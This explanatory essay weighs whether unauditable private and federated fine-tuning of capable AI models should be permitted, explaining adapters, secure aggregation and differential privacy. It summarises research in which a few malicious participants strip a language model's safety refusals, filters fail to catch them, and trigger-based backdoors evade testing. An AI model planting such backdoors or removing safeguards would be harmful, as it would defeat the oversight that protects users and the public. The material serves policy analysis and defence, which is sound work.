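# Should private, decentralised fine-tuning of capable AI models be permitted when no one can audit it?

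## Fine-tuning on private devices and across shared networks

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on new data. A hospital might train a general-purpose language model on its own discharge letters, so that the model drafts letters the way the hospital's doctors do. A hobbyist might do the same with a favourite novelist's works. For years most fine-tuning ran on rented servers or inside the companies that built the models. By late 2026 a good phone can do modest fine-tuning, a desktop computer can do more, and several institutions can fine-tune one model together over the internet while each keeps its data on its own machines.

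The main attraction of fine-tuning this way is that it keeps the data private, but outsiders who can't see the data can't easily check what the model learned from it. How serious this is depends a good deal on technical details, especially what the participants send each other and how large a model a given machine can handle.

### Weights and adapters

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights or parameters, arranged in tables called matrices. To produce text, a computer multiplies the input by one matrix after another to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. In pretraining, the computer works through an enormous body of text and sets the weights by adjusting them so that the predictions improve. Fine-tuning continues this adjustment on a smaller, chosen body of data. The resulting file contains slightly different weights and no record of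 the data used to change them. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model, because its weights are available to download, run and change.

Changing every weight takes a lot of memory because the computer has to store each weight along with its gradient (the direction and size of the next adjustment) and two further values for the training algorithm. *MobileFineTuner* (2025), which describes software for training on phones, gives a rule of thumb of 16 GB of memory per billion parameters at 16-bit precision. A model with 8 billion parameters would therefore need 128 GB, while typical phones in 2025 had between 4 and 16 GB.

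Adapters get around most of this. An adapter is a small set of added weights that the computer trains while the original weights stay fixed. The best-known method comes from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, short for low-rank adaptation. Take a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns. Leave it alone, and learn a correction to it as the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r}, \quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times k}$$

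The rank, $r$, is small. In GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, $d$ can be 12,288, so a $d \times d$ matrix holds about 151 million numbers. With $r = 4$, the matrices $B$ and $A$ together hold 98,304, fewer than one for every 1,500 in the original. Hu and colleagues attached adapters to only some of GPT-3's matrices, so they trained about 17.5 million numbers in all, roughly 0.01 percent of the model's weights. The file they had to save shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB, and the model did about as well on their tests as one with every weight retrained, sometimes better.

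An adapter can stay a separate file, which makes it easy to swap or share. People had made hundreds of thousands of them by 2023, according to *S-LoRA* (2023). An adapter's owner can also permanently add $BA$ to $W_0$, which produces ordinary weights of the usual size and leaves no separate adapter to inspect.

Even to train only an adapter, a machine must be able to hold the whole base model. Every training step still runs the data forward and then back through the entire frozen model, and LoRA saves only about a third of the arithmetic, as Geyko, Mosbach and Brinkmann (2026) point out in *Fine-Tuning a 3B-Parameter LLM on a Smartphone*. Memory for the base model therefore limits the size of model that most private devices can fine-tune.

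### One round of federated fine-tuning

Sometimes the useful data sits in many places and its owners will not pool it. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed an answer at Google, with phones in mind. They called it federated learning, and their algorithm, federated averaging, still underlies most of the field. Applied to fine-tuning, one round goes like this:

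1. A coordinator, the party that distributes the model and combines the results, picks some of the participants and sends them the current weights $w_t$. If they are training adapters, the base model travels once and only the adapter travels afterwards.
2. Each participant $k$ trains on its own $n_k$ examples, often passing over them several times, and arrives at its own version of the weights, $w_{t+1}^k$.
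3. The participant sends back the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$, called an update. The examples stay where they are.
4. The coordinator averages the results, giving more say to participants with more examples, and starts the next round from the new weights.

With $n$ for the total number of examples among the round's participants, the average is

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k$$

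Suppose three hospitals have 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records, so their shares of the total are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If their updates to one weight are +0.5, +0.1 and −0.1, the weight moves by 0.05 + 0.03 − 0.06 = +0.02. The smallest hospital's update was the largest, but averaging removed most of its effect.

Averaging two neural networks often gives nothing useful. McMahan and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to read handwritten digits, each network on its own 600 images. The average of the two performed badly when they started from different random weights, but when they started from the same weights, it did much better on the full training set than either network alone. Federated fine-tuning meets this second condition because everyone starts each round from the same model.

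Adapters also save bandwidth. McMahan and colleagues assumed that a phone would upload at 1 MB per second or less, and would take part only while charging and on unmetered Wi-Fi. At 1 MB per second, a 16-bit copy of a 3-billion-parameter model takes 100 minutes to send, while an adapter of a few megabytes takes seconds. *FedLoVA* (Khazaei, Buyukates and Hatzinakos, 2026) has each participant train two groups of adapter weights and share only one, which reduces traffic by a factor of up to 7.8 compared with earlier methods, at similar quality.

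Data that stays local can still leak through model updates. McMahan and colleagues noted that with a very simple text model, an update reveals exactly which words the user typed. Federations can therefore add secure aggregation, a protocol that lets the coordinator learn the sum of the updates but not any individual update, and differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can affect the result.

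### Distributed, federated and peer-to-peer training

Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) complain in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* that policy debates conflate the two terms. In their usage, distributed training spreads the work over distant sites under one central coordinator, while decentralised training uses computers contributed by a community, with no central coordinator. A federation of the kind McMahan and colleagues designed fits neither label well, because the machines and data have many owners but there is still a coordinator. Here, "decentralised fine-tuning" means any adaptation on participants' own machines, with or without a coordinator.

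Leading AI developers already routinely train models across several of their own sites. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 this way and Google trained Gemini 1.5, largely because it is hard to get enough electricity in one place. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt run over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt single sites first. The distance between sites hardly matters for oversight, because one company has the data, the updates and the weights, and a regulator knows whom to contact.

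Federations with a coordinator also work, though so far at a smaller scale. Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, built a system to link university computing clusters. They first planned to split a model between directly connected sites, but dropped the plan because institutional firewalls block such connections. In their working version, each site contacts a server on Amazon's cloud at set intervals, such as every ten minutes, to upload its changes and download the new model. They tested it by pretraining models of about a billion parameters or fewer. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, observe that federated averaging requires each participant to hold the full model, so the participant with the least memory sets the practical limit on model size. Larger models are probably possible, since a large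 hospital can buy a server that holds tens of billions of parameters.

The most striking results come from networks that anyone may join. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports pretraining a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet links. Participants could come and go freely, but each was expected to bring at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-centre chips. The model scores about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) used much more modest equipment. It reports pretraining an 8.6-billion-parameter model in 40 days on 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards. Each machine held only one slice of the model.

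Both networks had someone in charge. In the Covenant run, a validator scored the updates and decided whose would count. In Agora, a component called the Authorizer admitted newcomers, and services hosted by the startup Pluralis saved and monitored the run. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no training protocol was fully decentralised yet, and neither of these designs is.

Both were also pretraining runs. Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3* describes the best example of fine-tuning across a network. Nous took a 36-billion-parameter open-weight model from ByteDance and fine-tuned it on 24 nodes in scattered data centres. The nodes passed their updates directly to one another while a blockchain tracked the state of the run. Nous had already trained the model conventionally for comparison, and the version trained on the network did better on a suite of tests. Nous still chose the data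 and launched the run. The startup Prime Intellect has used more than 800 nodes to give a 32-billion-parameter model additional training in reasoning.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest internet pretraining runs used about a thousandth of the computation behind the leading models of the time, but that this computation was growing about 20-fold a year, against 5-fold at the frontier. This gap matters less for fine-tuning, which needs much less computation than pretraining. Lidin and colleagues pretrained on 1.1 trillion tokens, then fine-tuned outside the network on 14.8 billion, a little over one percent as many. A group that starts from a strong open-weight model can skip pretraining.

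### What a single device can adapt

Geyko and colleagues provide the clearest evidence of what a phone can do. They used an iPhone 17 Pro and a model with 3 billion parameters, which they quantized to store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. Training an adapter on one person's history of 405 product reviews took 1.74 hours and 47 percent of a battery charge. A history of 987 reviews drained a full battery when the run was little more than half done. The phone heats up and slows to about half its initial speed, and Apple's rules require the app to stay open with the screen on throughout. Phone-trained adapters still performed about as well as server-trained ones on a test of predicting how a user would tag films, with 48.6 percent accuracy compared with 48.8 percent.

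Three billion parameters is close to the limit for now, because iOS shuts down any app that uses more than about 6 GB of memory. The same phone could train an 8-billion-parameter model only on texts of up to 256 tokens, a couple of hundred words at most, and almost none of the reviews were that short once the task's instructions were added.

Home computers have no such rule and usually have more memory. A straight-line extrapolation from the phone measurements suggests that the 8-billion-parameter model would need 8 or 9 GB for texts of 1,024 tokens, which a mid-range gaming graphics card can supply. The estimate is rougher for larger models. LM Studio's *hermes-4.3-36b* page, a listing for people who run models at home, gives 21 GB as the minimum memory for using the 36-billion-parameter Hermes. Training an adapter takes more than that, so an expensive home machine could probably do it,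 but an ordinary laptop could not. The biggest open-weight models need far more memory. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters, and its weights fill about 335 GB even at 4 bits each.

### Four cases

People arguing about "private fine-tuning" tend to misunderstand each other when one is picturing a phone keyboard and the other an anonymous network. Most of what the term refers to falls into four cases.

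In the **phone federation**, a company improves a model on millions of its customers' phones. McMahan and colleagues designed for this situation, and their examples included predicting the next word a user will type. In the **hospital consortium**, hospitals jointly adapt an open-weight model on patient records that none of them may hand over, and a coordinator combines the updates. In the **open network**, anyone may join and no one is in charge. In the **home computer** case, one person downloads a model and adapts it alone.

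| Case | Who holds the data | Who holds the updates | Who holds the final weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone federation | Each phone's owner | The phones, then the company that combines them | The company, which can send copies back to the phones |
| Hospital consortium | Each hospital | The hospitals, then the coordinator | Every member hospital, and normally the coordinator |
| Open network | Each participant | The participants, who exchange them | Everyone, or nobody in full |
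| Home computer | One person | The same person; nothing leaves the machine | The same person |

The open network does not yet exist in its pure form. The Covenant and Agora runs used public text, so their participants had no data to keep private. Covenant's validator checked that participants had trained on their assigned text by testing whether an update improved the model more on that text than on other text. The validator needs the text to run this check, so a network whose members train on private data could not use it.

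Access to the final weights can also differ. Lidin and colleagues published theirs for anyone to download. In Agora no participant ever has the complete model, although one could collect the slices by repeatedly leaving and rejoining. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a countermeasure that keeps altering the slices during the run, so that pieces copied at different times do not fit together. Reassembling a working model would then cost about as much as training one from scratch. With this countermeasure, the contributors could own and use a model that none of them can copy in full or give to an inspector.

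### The claimed benefits

The most cited benefit is access to data. Singh, Lu and colleagues, in *A Perspective on Decentralizing AI*, describe how privacy concerns and commercial rivalry keep patient records, clinical trial results and personal health measurements in separate stores. Kryś and colleagues add private conversations, readings from cars and camera footage, and note that countries could cooperate on a model without sending their citizens' data abroad. The hospital consortium fits this argument best, because its members cannot pool their data and few people would object to its purpose.

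The benefit of fine-tuning on a phone is personalisation. Geyko and colleagues measured this on seven tasks, using adapters trained on individual users' histories. The gains were uneven. Film tagging accuracy rose from 36 to 49 percent, but most of the other tasks improved only a little, and scores on two fell slightly. People with long histories benefited more, so the gains may grow as phones accumulate more of their owners' writing.

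Decentralisation also affects who holds power over AI. A handful of companies train the leading models, and their customers depend on them for access and must accept their rules. In *Alternatives to Concentrated AI* (2026), Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen of the Decentralization Research Center drew on 36 interviews and nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards to argue that this concentration need not last. They concede that chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training remain concentrated. Kryś and colleagues also expect the largest companies to keep their lead, since those companies can adopt any useful technique that the decentralised projects invent. The four cases differ sharply in how much power they shift away from companies. A phone federation leaves the company in full possession of the model, so Singh and colleagues regard federated learning as only a partial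 step. The home computer makes its owner independent of any provider, but only with models that somebody else has chosen to release.

Some advocates also cite transparency. Luo and colleagues object that closed commercial training is hard to audit, and Singh and colleagues expect a system with many participants to be easier to check than one with a single owner. That is plausible where the code, data and updates are all public, as in the Covenant run, but much less plausible where the participants' data is private.

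An audit here means a check by someone other than the trainer. It can cover the data, the training process, the resulting weights and the behaviour of the finished model, but how much an outsider can check depends on the case. The phone company cannot show anyone its customers' messages but could let an outsider test the final model, whereas the person at home can keep everything hidden.

A capable model here means one that could materially help someone cause severe harm if its safeguards were removed. A small phone model with an adapter for tagging films is unlikely to qualify. The question is whether the law should permit people and institutions to fine-tune a capable model on machines they control, alone or jointly, when nobody else can check the data, the training, the weights or the resulting model's behaviour.

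## What privacy techniques hide from an auditor

An auditor can look in five places to find out what a model has learned. The training data shows what someone tried to teach the model. The individual updates show how each participant's data moved the weights in a given round. The training code shows what the participants' machines were supposed to do, such as filter out certain material before training. The final weights are the model itself, and anyone with a copy can test it as often as they like. Finally, an auditor without a copy of the weights can still study how the model behaves in use, either from logs or by sending questions to a running service.

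Privacy techniques hide only some of these five objects. A coordinator who combines federated learning with secure aggregation sees neither the data nor the individual updates, but ends up with ordinary weights that anyone with access can test.

### What an update gives away

Participants can't hand all their updates to an auditor and keep their data private, because in practice updates reveal a lot about the data behind them. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2016) explains how updates leak typed words, a problem McMahan and colleagues had noticed earlier. A model that predicts the next word commonly has at least one weight tied to each word in its vocabulary, and training moves that weight only if the user recently typed the word.

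In *TIGER*, Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026) later recovered private running text from participants' updates to current language models, including a 4-billion-parameter one from Google. They took the position of a coordinator who follows the rules but studies the updates it receives. Their reconstructions scored above 70 percent on a measure of word overlap with the original, even after the participant had added a little random noise to the update.

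Participants can also recover each other's training data. Each receives the combined model after every round and can use it to work out the combined update. Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning*, recovered up to 80 percent of the other participants' sentences word for word from that update alone. In one test they recovered 100 of 128 short sentences belonging to four other participants. Their method works fully only on one family of model designs and only when participants retrain every weight instead of an adapter. It recovers less as the amount of text in the round grows, and every level of noise they tried stopped it completely.

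Kalikman and colleagues' attack succeeded despite weak noise and Shrikanth and colleagues' did not, probably in part because a single participant's update carries a much clearer signal than a sum over many. A federation therefore needs enough noise to defeat the best available attack, and the attacks keep improving. This complicates oversight, because an auditor allowed to inspect individual updates may also be able to read much of the data.

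### Secure aggregation with three participants

In secure aggregation, as Bonawitz and colleagues designed it, each pair of participants agrees on a secret number, called a mask. One adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 3 and −2 to the same weight and want to combine them. A and B agree on a mask of 7, A and C on −4, and B and C on 10.

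| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | + 7 − 4 | 8 |
| B | 3 | − 7 + 10 | 6 |
| C | −2 | + 4 − 10 | −8 |
| Total | 6 | 0 | 6 |

The coordinator receives 8, 6 and −8, none of which is anyone's real update, and adds them to get 6, the correct total. The same thing happens with any number of participants. If participant $u$ has update $x_u$ and shares the mask $p_{u,v}$ with participant $v$, it sends

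$$y_u = x_u + \sum_{v} p_{u,v}, \qquad p_{u,v} = -p_{v,u}$$

and since every mask appears once with each sign, the sum of all the $y_u$ equals the sum of all the $x_u$. Real protocols draw the masks at random from the whole range of permitted numbers and let the arithmetic wrap around, as hours do on a clock. Each masked number is then equally likely to be anything in the range, so it reveals nothing by itself.

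Most of the engineering deals with participants who drop out partway through. If C's connection fails after the masks are set, C's masks no longer cancel and the total is useless. Bonawitz and colleagues have the participants give one another fragments of their secrets in advance, so that if enough of them remain, they can together rebuild the missing masks. A dishonest coordinator could pretend that C had dropped out and ask the others to help unmask C's number. Each participant therefore adds a second mask of its own, and the others will help remove one of C's two kinds of mask but never both. With about a thousand users and a million weights, each user sends 1.73 times as much data as without protection. *DisAgg* (2026) describes a later version in which each participant shares masks with only a few neighbours, which greatly reduces the overhead of running large federations.

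The protection weakens in small groups. If A and C share their updates with each other, they can subtract them from the total of 6 and learn that B's was 3. This hardly matters among ten thousand phones, but a consortium might have only five hospitals, some of them competitors.

### A harmful update in the sum

If hospital B, or someone who has broken into its computers, submits a harmful update of 23 instead of 3, B sends 26 and the total rises from 6 to 26. The coordinator may notice that the total looks odd compared with earlier rounds, although honest totals vary too.

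B's message of 26 doesn't show that B's update was harmful. If A and B had agreed on a mask of −13 instead of 7, an honest B with an update of 3 and a harmful A with an update of 25 would have produced the same three messages, 8, 26 and −8. The coordinator doesn't know the masks, so the messages are equally consistent with both cases and with every other set of updates that adds up to 26. An auditor with the coordinator's complete records couldn't tell these cases apart either.

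A real harmful update would also be harder to notice than this one, because it would consist of small changes to millions of weights. More generally, *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) notes that "stronger privacy often reduces the observability needed for robust filtering".

### Differential privacy

Even with secure aggregation the total can leak, as Shrikanth and colleagues showed. Differential privacy limits that leak.

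Take a training procedure $M$ that involves some randomness, and two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one person's data. In the standard definition, which Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, also use, $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $E$ of possible results,

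$$\Pr[M(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[M(D') \in E] + \delta$$

Adding or removing one person can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$, apart from a small allowance $\delta$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the factor is about 1.1, so the finished model reveals almost nothing about whether that person took part. With $\varepsilon = 1$ the factor is 2.7, and with $\varepsilon = 3$ it is 20, a much weaker guarantee. "One person" can mean a participant with all their data, which suits phones, or a single record, which suits hospitals that want to protect each patient.

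To protect whole participants, a federation usually clips and then adds noise. Clipping shrinks any update larger than a fixed limit $S$ down to that limit. The coordinator then adds random noise, with a standard deviation of $\sigma S$, to the sum over the round's $m$ participants:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \frac{1}{m}\left(\sum_{k} \mathrm{Clip}(\Delta_k, S) + \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 S^2)\right)$$

With a limit of 4, the three hospitals' updates become 4, 3 and −2, which add up to 5. If $\sigma = 1$, the noise typically shifts the total by about 4, which is almost as large as the total itself. Ten thousand phones would need no more noise than three hospitals, and averaging over ten thousand updates makes that noise negligible. Differential privacy for whole participants therefore reduces model quality far less in a phone federation than in a small consortium. Strong settings reduce quality even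 when they protect only single records. *SafeLM* (2026) reports that language models get significantly worse at predicting text when $\varepsilon$ is below 3.

Clipping does help against harmful updates. Hospital B's 23 shrinks to 4, so the total rises by 1, from 5 to 6, instead of by 20. Xie and colleagues proved that differential privacy limits the damage a bounded number of harmful participants can do, whatever attack they use. The limit loosens quickly as their number grows, because the guarantee for a group of $g$ participants replaces $\varepsilon$ with $g\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1$, one participant can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of at most 2.7, and five together by at most 148. Xie and colleagues ran their experiments on small image and text classifiers, so the results don't show how much protection a large language model would get.

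Privacy noise doesn't identify a harmful participant or remove harmful effects that other participants' updates failed to cancel out. It can also make harmful updates harder for a coordinator to filter out. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that the noise weakens these updates but also hides the statistical differences that filters use to recognise them.

Clipping also depends on participants' honesty when a federation combines it with secure aggregation, because they must clip their own updates before masking them, as they do in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026). A dishonest participant can skip the clipping unless the coordinator demands a mathematical proof that the hidden update is within the limit.

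### Unsafe participants in a jointly tuned language model

Ye, Chai and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Safety Attack and Defense in Federated Instruction Tuning*, measured how much a few participants could weaken a language model's safety training, which teaches it to refuse dangerous requests. They simulated ten participants jointly training an adapter for Llama 2 7B. When all ten were honest, the finished model responded safely to 66 percent of a standard set of harmful requests, as judged by another AI model. When three of the ten trained on unsafe examples, the figure fell to 11 percent with one collection of examples and 26 percent with another. Results were similar with a hundred participants, thirty of them harmful.

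A coordinator who checked only the model's general usefulness would not have detected the harmful participants, because the helpfulness score was the same with and without them. Ye and colleagues also tried six established filters that compare updates and discard or discount suspicious ones. The best raised the safety score from 11 to only 17, and one filter excluded two honest participants. Ye and colleagues think the filters failed because honest and harmful participants both teach the model to answer directly and in detail, so their updates look alike. The filters had full access to the individual updates, so secure aggregation did not cause the failure.

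Their repair does not involve identifying the harmful participants. After the last round, the coordinator fine-tunes the combined adapter on about a thousand examples of safe refusals and ordinary helpful answers, which another language model can generate. This raised the safety score to 83 percent, higher than in the federation with no harmful participants, and left helpfulness unchanged. The repair works with secure aggregation because it needs only the combined model, but the coordinator must be honest and know what kind of harm to correct.

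Participants can also train on toxic data without realising it. *FedDetox* (2026) addresses this by cleaning the data on each participant's device before training.

A later paper, *Safe-FedLLM* (Tao, Tian and colleagues, 2026), repeated the experiment on the newer Llama 3.1 8B and found the same weakness. Three harmful participants in ten cut the safety score from 76 to 12 percent, and two in ten cut it to 16 percent. Seven established filters again did little. Tao and colleagues then trained a simple classifier in advance on labelled examples of honest and harmful adapter updates. Using it restored the score to 79 percent and added about 3 percent to the training time. So the two kinds of update do differ detectably, and the older filters missed the difference because they used the wrong method.

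The classifier has three practical limits. It transfers poorly to other base models, and it requires all participants to start their adapters from the same random numbers. Its training also drew on the same unsafe datasets as the simulated attacks, so it may do worse against unfamiliar kinds of harm. *Safe-FCL* (2026) adapts its detector as the federation moves from one task to the next, but still trains it on labelled honest and harmful updates.

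The larger problem for a private federation is that the classifier reads each participant's update, which secure aggregation is designed to prevent. The privacy advantage that Tao and colleagues claim for their method, that it never touches the raw data, is modest given how much text Kalikman and colleagues recovered from updates.

Some techniques compromise between privacy and auditing. *SAFELearning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) sorts participants into random subgroups and reveals only each subgroup's total. If a hundred participants form ten groups of ten, a suspicious total narrows the search to ten people without exposing any of them. Smaller groups would narrow the search further but weaken privacy. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025) has participants test the combined model on their own data and report how well it performs. The coordinator uses these reports to decide whom to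 trust in later rounds, without needing any individual update.

### What an auditor can reach in each case

The four cases from the previous section differ considerably when compared on the five objects of an audit. The table assumes that participants use secure aggregation where they can, and that whoever controls an object is willing or legally required to show it.

| Case | Training data | Individual updates | Training code | Final weights | Behaviour in use |
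|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone federation | Hidden on the phones | Hidden; only totals visible | Company can show it | Company can provide a copy | Testable on a copy; real use stays on the phones |
| Hospital consortium | Each hospital can show only its own | Hidden; only totals visible | Members can show it | Any member can provide a copy | Testable on a copy; logs contain patient data |
| Open network | Visible if public, hidden if private | Visible to other participants unless masked | Usually published | Visible if published; otherwise perhaps nobody has them all | Testable if the network runs the model for outsiders |
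| Home computer | Hidden | None leave the machine | Hidden | Hidden unless the owner shares them | Hidden unless the owner gives access |

The training code column is optimistic in its first three rows. Published code shows what the machines should have run, but an auditor would need something like hardware attestation, a signed report from the processor, to confirm that they ran it. An open network can also hide more than today's networks do. *Privacy-Preserving, Dropout-Resilient Aggregation in Decentralized Learning* (2024) adapts pairwise masks to participants who exchange updates with their neighbours and have no central server. The Covenant network scores each participant's update, which a network using these masks could not do.

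"No one can audit it" is therefore strictly true only where the final weights are private too. Even if a hospital consortium keeps every record private and masks every update, an outsider with the finished model can still ask it ten thousand dangerous questions and count the refusals. If the consortium refuses to hand over the model, a contract or a law could require it to. A model on a home computer is the clearest case of one that auditors can't reach. A model split among the members of an open network is nearly as hard to reach, though outsiders could still test it if they can query it through the network.

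Secure aggregation and differential privacy protect people who must send information to others. Someone who trains a model alone at home sends nothing, so they don't need these techniques to hide their training from an auditor. A rule aimed at the techniques would not affect home users, but it would burden the hospitals and phone companies, whose models an auditor can test.

### Testing the finished weights

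During fine-tuning, someone can plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model can then pass every test that doesn't include the trigger. *BaFFLe* (2020) calls backdoors "inherently hard to detect", because only the attacker knows which inputs set them off.

Ordinary testing does little to reveal a trigger planted in a model. If a model passes 10,000 randomly chosen tests without a failure, a statistician can be 95 percent confident that it fails on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 inputs of the same kind. This is reassuring about ordinary users, whose inputs resemble the tests, but the person who planted the trigger can use it every time. A trigger made of five words from a vocabulary of 50,000 is one of about $3 \times 10^{23}$ possible phrases, so no test suite will find it by chance.

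*BaFFLe* has the participants judge the combined model instead of inspecting individual updates, so it is compatible with secure aggregation. Their data is more varied than a central test suite's, but they still have to come across inputs on which the model behaves suspiciously. The repair by Ye and colleagues may not help much either, since they tested it against a model that gave unsafe answers openly.

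Backdoors matter most when the person who trains a model wants to deceive the people who use or inspect it, such as a malicious hospital in a consortium or a stranger who publishes an adapter. Someone who fine-tunes a model at home for their own harmful purposes has no reason to hide its behaviour from themselves. A simple test would therefore often expose the home user's model, if anyone could run it. In a federation, an auditor may have the weights and still miss the problem.

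Access to the weights helps an auditor a lot, but it can't fully replace knowing how the model was trained. An auditor who saw the training data might spot an unusual phrase and the bad answers paired with it.

### Structured transparency

Much of this conflict arises because the usual choices are to show an auditor everything or nothing. In *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*, Bluemke, Collins and colleagues propose a more precise approach called structured transparency. The first step is to ask who needs to know what, when, and what they may do with the knowledge, and the second is to build a system that reveals this information and as little else as possible.

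Bluemke and colleagues use a driver's licence to illustrate what they call the bundling problem. A barman needs to know only that a customer is old enough to drink, but the licence also reveals a date of birth, a height and other details. The customer has to show the whole card because a date of birth cut out of it would convince nobody. They describe three other problems. The first is that whoever receives information can copy it and pass it on. The second is that whoever stores information can edit it before handing it over, so the model in use may not be the one that was approved. The third is that a trusted inspector, who helps with these problems, knows even more than the other parties and also needs watching.

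Bluemke and colleagues divide the task into five parts, illustrated here with a consortium of hospitals. Input privacy lets the hospitals train a model together without anyone else reading their records, and federated learning with secure aggregation largely provides it. Output privacy, which differential privacy is meant to provide, stops anyone from working backwards from the finished model to a patient. Input verification would show that the records came from real hospitals, and output verification would show that the training ran as agreed. Flow governance settles who can change the arrangements, for instance by requiring several members to consent before anyone opens a particular file.

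Secure aggregation and differential privacy provide both kinds of privacy but neither kind of verification, so a federation that uses them can look opaque. Bluemke and colleagues warn that privacy alone can conflict with the need to check whether information is accurate and trustworthy. An auditor of the consortium would usually need to know only that every update was within the agreed limit, that the agreed code ran, and that the model under test is the one the doctors use. A hospital could in principle prove each of these three facts without opening its records. The auditor would rarely need a patient's name or a single hospital's update.

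Bluemke and colleagues cite a related project outside fine-tuning. Twitter, Microsoft and the governments of the United States, France and New Zealand set it up to let outside researchers audit the two companies' recommendation systems. It relies on software originally written for federated learning.

A weakness of this approach is that someone must know in advance what to ask. An inspector browsing the training data may notice something nobody thought to look for, such as a strange phrase that keeps recurring. A system that answers only agreed questions prevents this kind of discovery, so it is likely to miss a backdoor.

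It also needs participants who are willing to answer or can be compelled to. Hospitals, for example, have licences to protect and reasons to want a regulator's approval. A person fine-tuning a model at home sends no information to anyone, so there is no flow of information to structure unless the law first requires them to report.

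## When a fine-tuned model is capable enough to matter

A model that tags films and a model that can break into company networks are equally hard to audit if their owners keep them private, but only the second could materially help someone cause severe harm. Most models are harder to classify. Researchers and lawmakers mostly judge whether a model counts as capable by its training compute, measured dangerous ability or marginal risk, and these criteria can give different results for the same model.

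### Three definitions of "capable"

Three models make useful test cases. The smallest is a 3-billion-parameter model like the one Geyko and colleagues fine-tuned on an iPhone. The next is the 36-billion-parameter Hermes, which someone could probably fine-tune on an expensive home computer. The largest is GLM-5.3, a 753-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August 2026 with weights anyone can download.

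Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that went into a model, and it is the easiest of the three to calculate. A common estimate is

$$C \approx 6ND$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. With 10 trillion tokens each, a 3-billion-parameter model would need about $1.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, a 36-billion-parameter model $2.2 \times 10^{24}$ and a 400-billion-parameter model $2.4 \times 10^{25}$. A developer can work this out before training starts, which makes it attractive to lawmakers, including those who wrote a threshold of $10^{25}$ into the EU's AI Act.

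Compute is a poor guide to fine-tuning, though. Training the 36-billion-parameter model on another million tokens raises its total compute by one part in ten million, whatever the tokens are about. Compute can also miss large differences between finished models. A threshold on pretraining compute would treat GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2, which came out in June, alike. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3* (2026), the two models have the same base, and every improvement came from post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished product. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks, and GLM-5.3 scored 54.4.

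Measuring dangerous ability directly avoids both problems. Testers give a model tasks that stand in for harmful work, such as answering specialist biology questions or attacking a simulated network, preferably with its safeguards switched off, since a malicious user would switch them off too. GLM-5.3 is clearly capable by this measure, at least in cybersecurity. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular set it 13 multi-stage attacks and that it completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. The 3-billion-parameter model almost certainly isn't capable. Hermes is harder to place, because government institutes mostly test the models they expect to lead the field.

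Marginal risk is the risk a practice adds to what people could already do without it. It depends on the alternatives, so it can change while the model stays the same. It is close to zero for the phone model. Fine-tuning Hermes for hacking probably adds little while anyone can download GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 added risk when its weights came out, because no other open-weight model matched it on cyber tasks, but an equally dangerous model released a month later would have added almost nothing. Judging each release only against the last can therefore hide a steady build-up of risk. If ten releases each improve an attacker's chances by 10 percent, no single release looks serious, but together they multiply the chances by 2.6.

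A rule on fine-tuning can affect only the marginal risk, which is the risk that fine-tuning adds. Once GLM-5.3's weights are public, such a rule can't reduce the risk from what the unmodified model can already do. Measured ability is therefore the best way to identify the models that deserve attention, but the effect of a rule on fine-tuning them is best estimated from the marginal risk. Fine-tuning can add risk by removing a model's refusals, teaching it dangerous skills, or making it misbehave in ways nobody intended.

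### Removing refusals

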